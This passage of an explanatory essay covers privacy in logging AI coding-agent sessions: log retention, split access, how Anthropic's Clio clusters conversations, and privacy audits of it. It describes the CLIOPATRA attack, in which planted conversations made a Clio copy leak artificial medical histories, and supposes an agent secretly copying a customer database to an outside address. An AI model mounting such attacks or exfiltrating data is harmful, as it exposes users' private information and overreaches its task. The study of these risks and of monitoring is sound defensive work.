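These tools work best on data with a regular format, such as card numbers, which Marta's remark about her son lacks. A filter that removed everything personal from her message might also remove her explanation that she had the wrong database.

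A company can also delete full logs quickly unless something goes wrong. It could keep them for 30 days, then reduce each one to the time, the model, the tools used and the result. With 200 developers who each run ten sessions per working day, it would hold about 44,000 full logs at any time, compared with about 500,000 if it kept them for a year. After an accident involving 40 sessions, it would keep those 40 logs and continue deleting the rest. The statement that Kainan and Hershman propose would suit this arrangement because it contains a digital fingerprint of each log, which can prove that nobody has altered a saved copy without revealing the conversation.

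The main weakness is that some accidents take longer than a month to discover. An agent's mistake in an invoicing program might go unnoticed until the annual accounts are prepared. The AI Act also requires certain logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, though those logs could be less detailed than a full transcript.

Holds, which prevent records from being deleted, can also expand to cover more data, as when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve the deleted chats of most ChatGPT users. A company should therefore specify which sessions a hold covers, why it needs them and when the hold ends.

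Splitting access between teams limits who can read the logs that remain. Marta's employer could replace developers' names with codes, give the logs to a security team, and have a second team keep the list matching codes to names. Both teams would have to agree before anyone could look up whose session a log recorded. The codes wouldn't hide Marta from a manager who knew she was the only person working on payments that day, so the managers who assess developers should not have access to the logs.

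Software can answer many routine questions without showing anyone a log. In Kainan and Hershman's scheme, a program checks whether a change has a named reviewer and came from an approved model, and blocks it otherwise. A manager would learn only that Marta's change had passed, not how long she took to approve each step. But access rules can fail, as they did at Meta, and an employer can change them after an expensive accident.

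### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to learn how people use its AI without learning what any individual did. Tamkin and colleagues describe how the system works.

First, a model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. The model has instructions to leave out private information. For Marta's session it might write, "The user wants to limit payment retries in an online shop."

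Second, another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A method called k-means then uses these numbers to group the answers. It assigns each answer to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It might group Marta's session with several hundred others about online payments.

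Third, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again leaving out private information. Finally, another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Clio arranges the rest into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

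Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. When they tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

### Tests of Clio's privacy

Tamkin and colleagues audited Clio's results for 5,000 real conversations and found no groups containing private information. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports a harder test that year, in which the company gave a privacy team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of three studies. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description used distinctive phrases from that software. Anthropic did not consider this a breach of privacy,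 but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on real public chats and artificial medical ones, and added conversations designed to make it reveal private information. An attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65 percent of the artificial chats, almost always correctly. Clio's automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

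The 65 percent figure is not an estimate of the risk to Claude's users, because the researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system and the attack succeeded less often when they analysed more chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It selects conversations at random from a huge number, publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, and has staff review the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also argue that the Imperial College audit doesn't rule out the attack. This seems right, because the Imperial team worked only from finished results and could not add conversations.

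The practical danger is probably small for now, but the protection depends on attackers deciding that an attack isn't worth the trouble. Differential privacy would mathematically guarantee that adding or removing one person's data could change the likely results only slightly. Tamkin and colleagues thought this would be difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions, although Annamalai and colleagues mention a newer system, Urania, that provides formal guarantees.

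Aggregates also protect people less in a small organisation. Anthropic can require many accounts in each group because it has so many users. At a company with 200 developers, a group of five people asking about payments may be the payments team.

### New uses and readers

Anthropic has used Clio for both research and safety since the beginning, but in safety investigations it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. Anthropic needs this exception because it has to identify an account to ban it. But the privacy tests of Clio's research results don't apply to these investigations, and an operator can turn a tool for studying groups of users into one for finding individuals by changing a few settings.

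In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers design studies for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The studies excluded business customers' data, and the researchers never saw the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic, the Stanford group found that people gave AI consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude, and METR is estimating how much time coding agents save.

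METR's study used conversations from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Measuring how much time developers save is a different purpose, although METR received only aggregates and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed aggregate analysis. This is a mild form of scope creep, and Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic also gives its safety team aggregated evidence of misuse from such studies, so research results can prompt an investigation that may identify individual accounts.

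### Finding one dangerous session

Suppose one of 100,000 agents copies a customer database to an outside address while fixing a payment program. Clio's summary of the session might mention only the payment program, and Clio would then group the session with hundreds of harmless ones. If the summary did mention the copying, the session might still end up in a large group whose description left out the copying, or in a tiny group, which Clio would discard. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

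Lowering the minimum group size to one could reveal the session, but it would also produce descriptions of other people who had merely asked an unusual question. The company would still have to link the description to the account before it could stop the agent or warn the customers. Any system that can do this has to examine sessions individually and keep a way to identify whose they are.

Aggregate data can still make such checks less intrusive. Anthropic used Clio to compare its safety software's flags with a separate rating of how worrying the conversations were, and found that the software often wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Correcting these errors gives human reviewers fewer reasons to read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.
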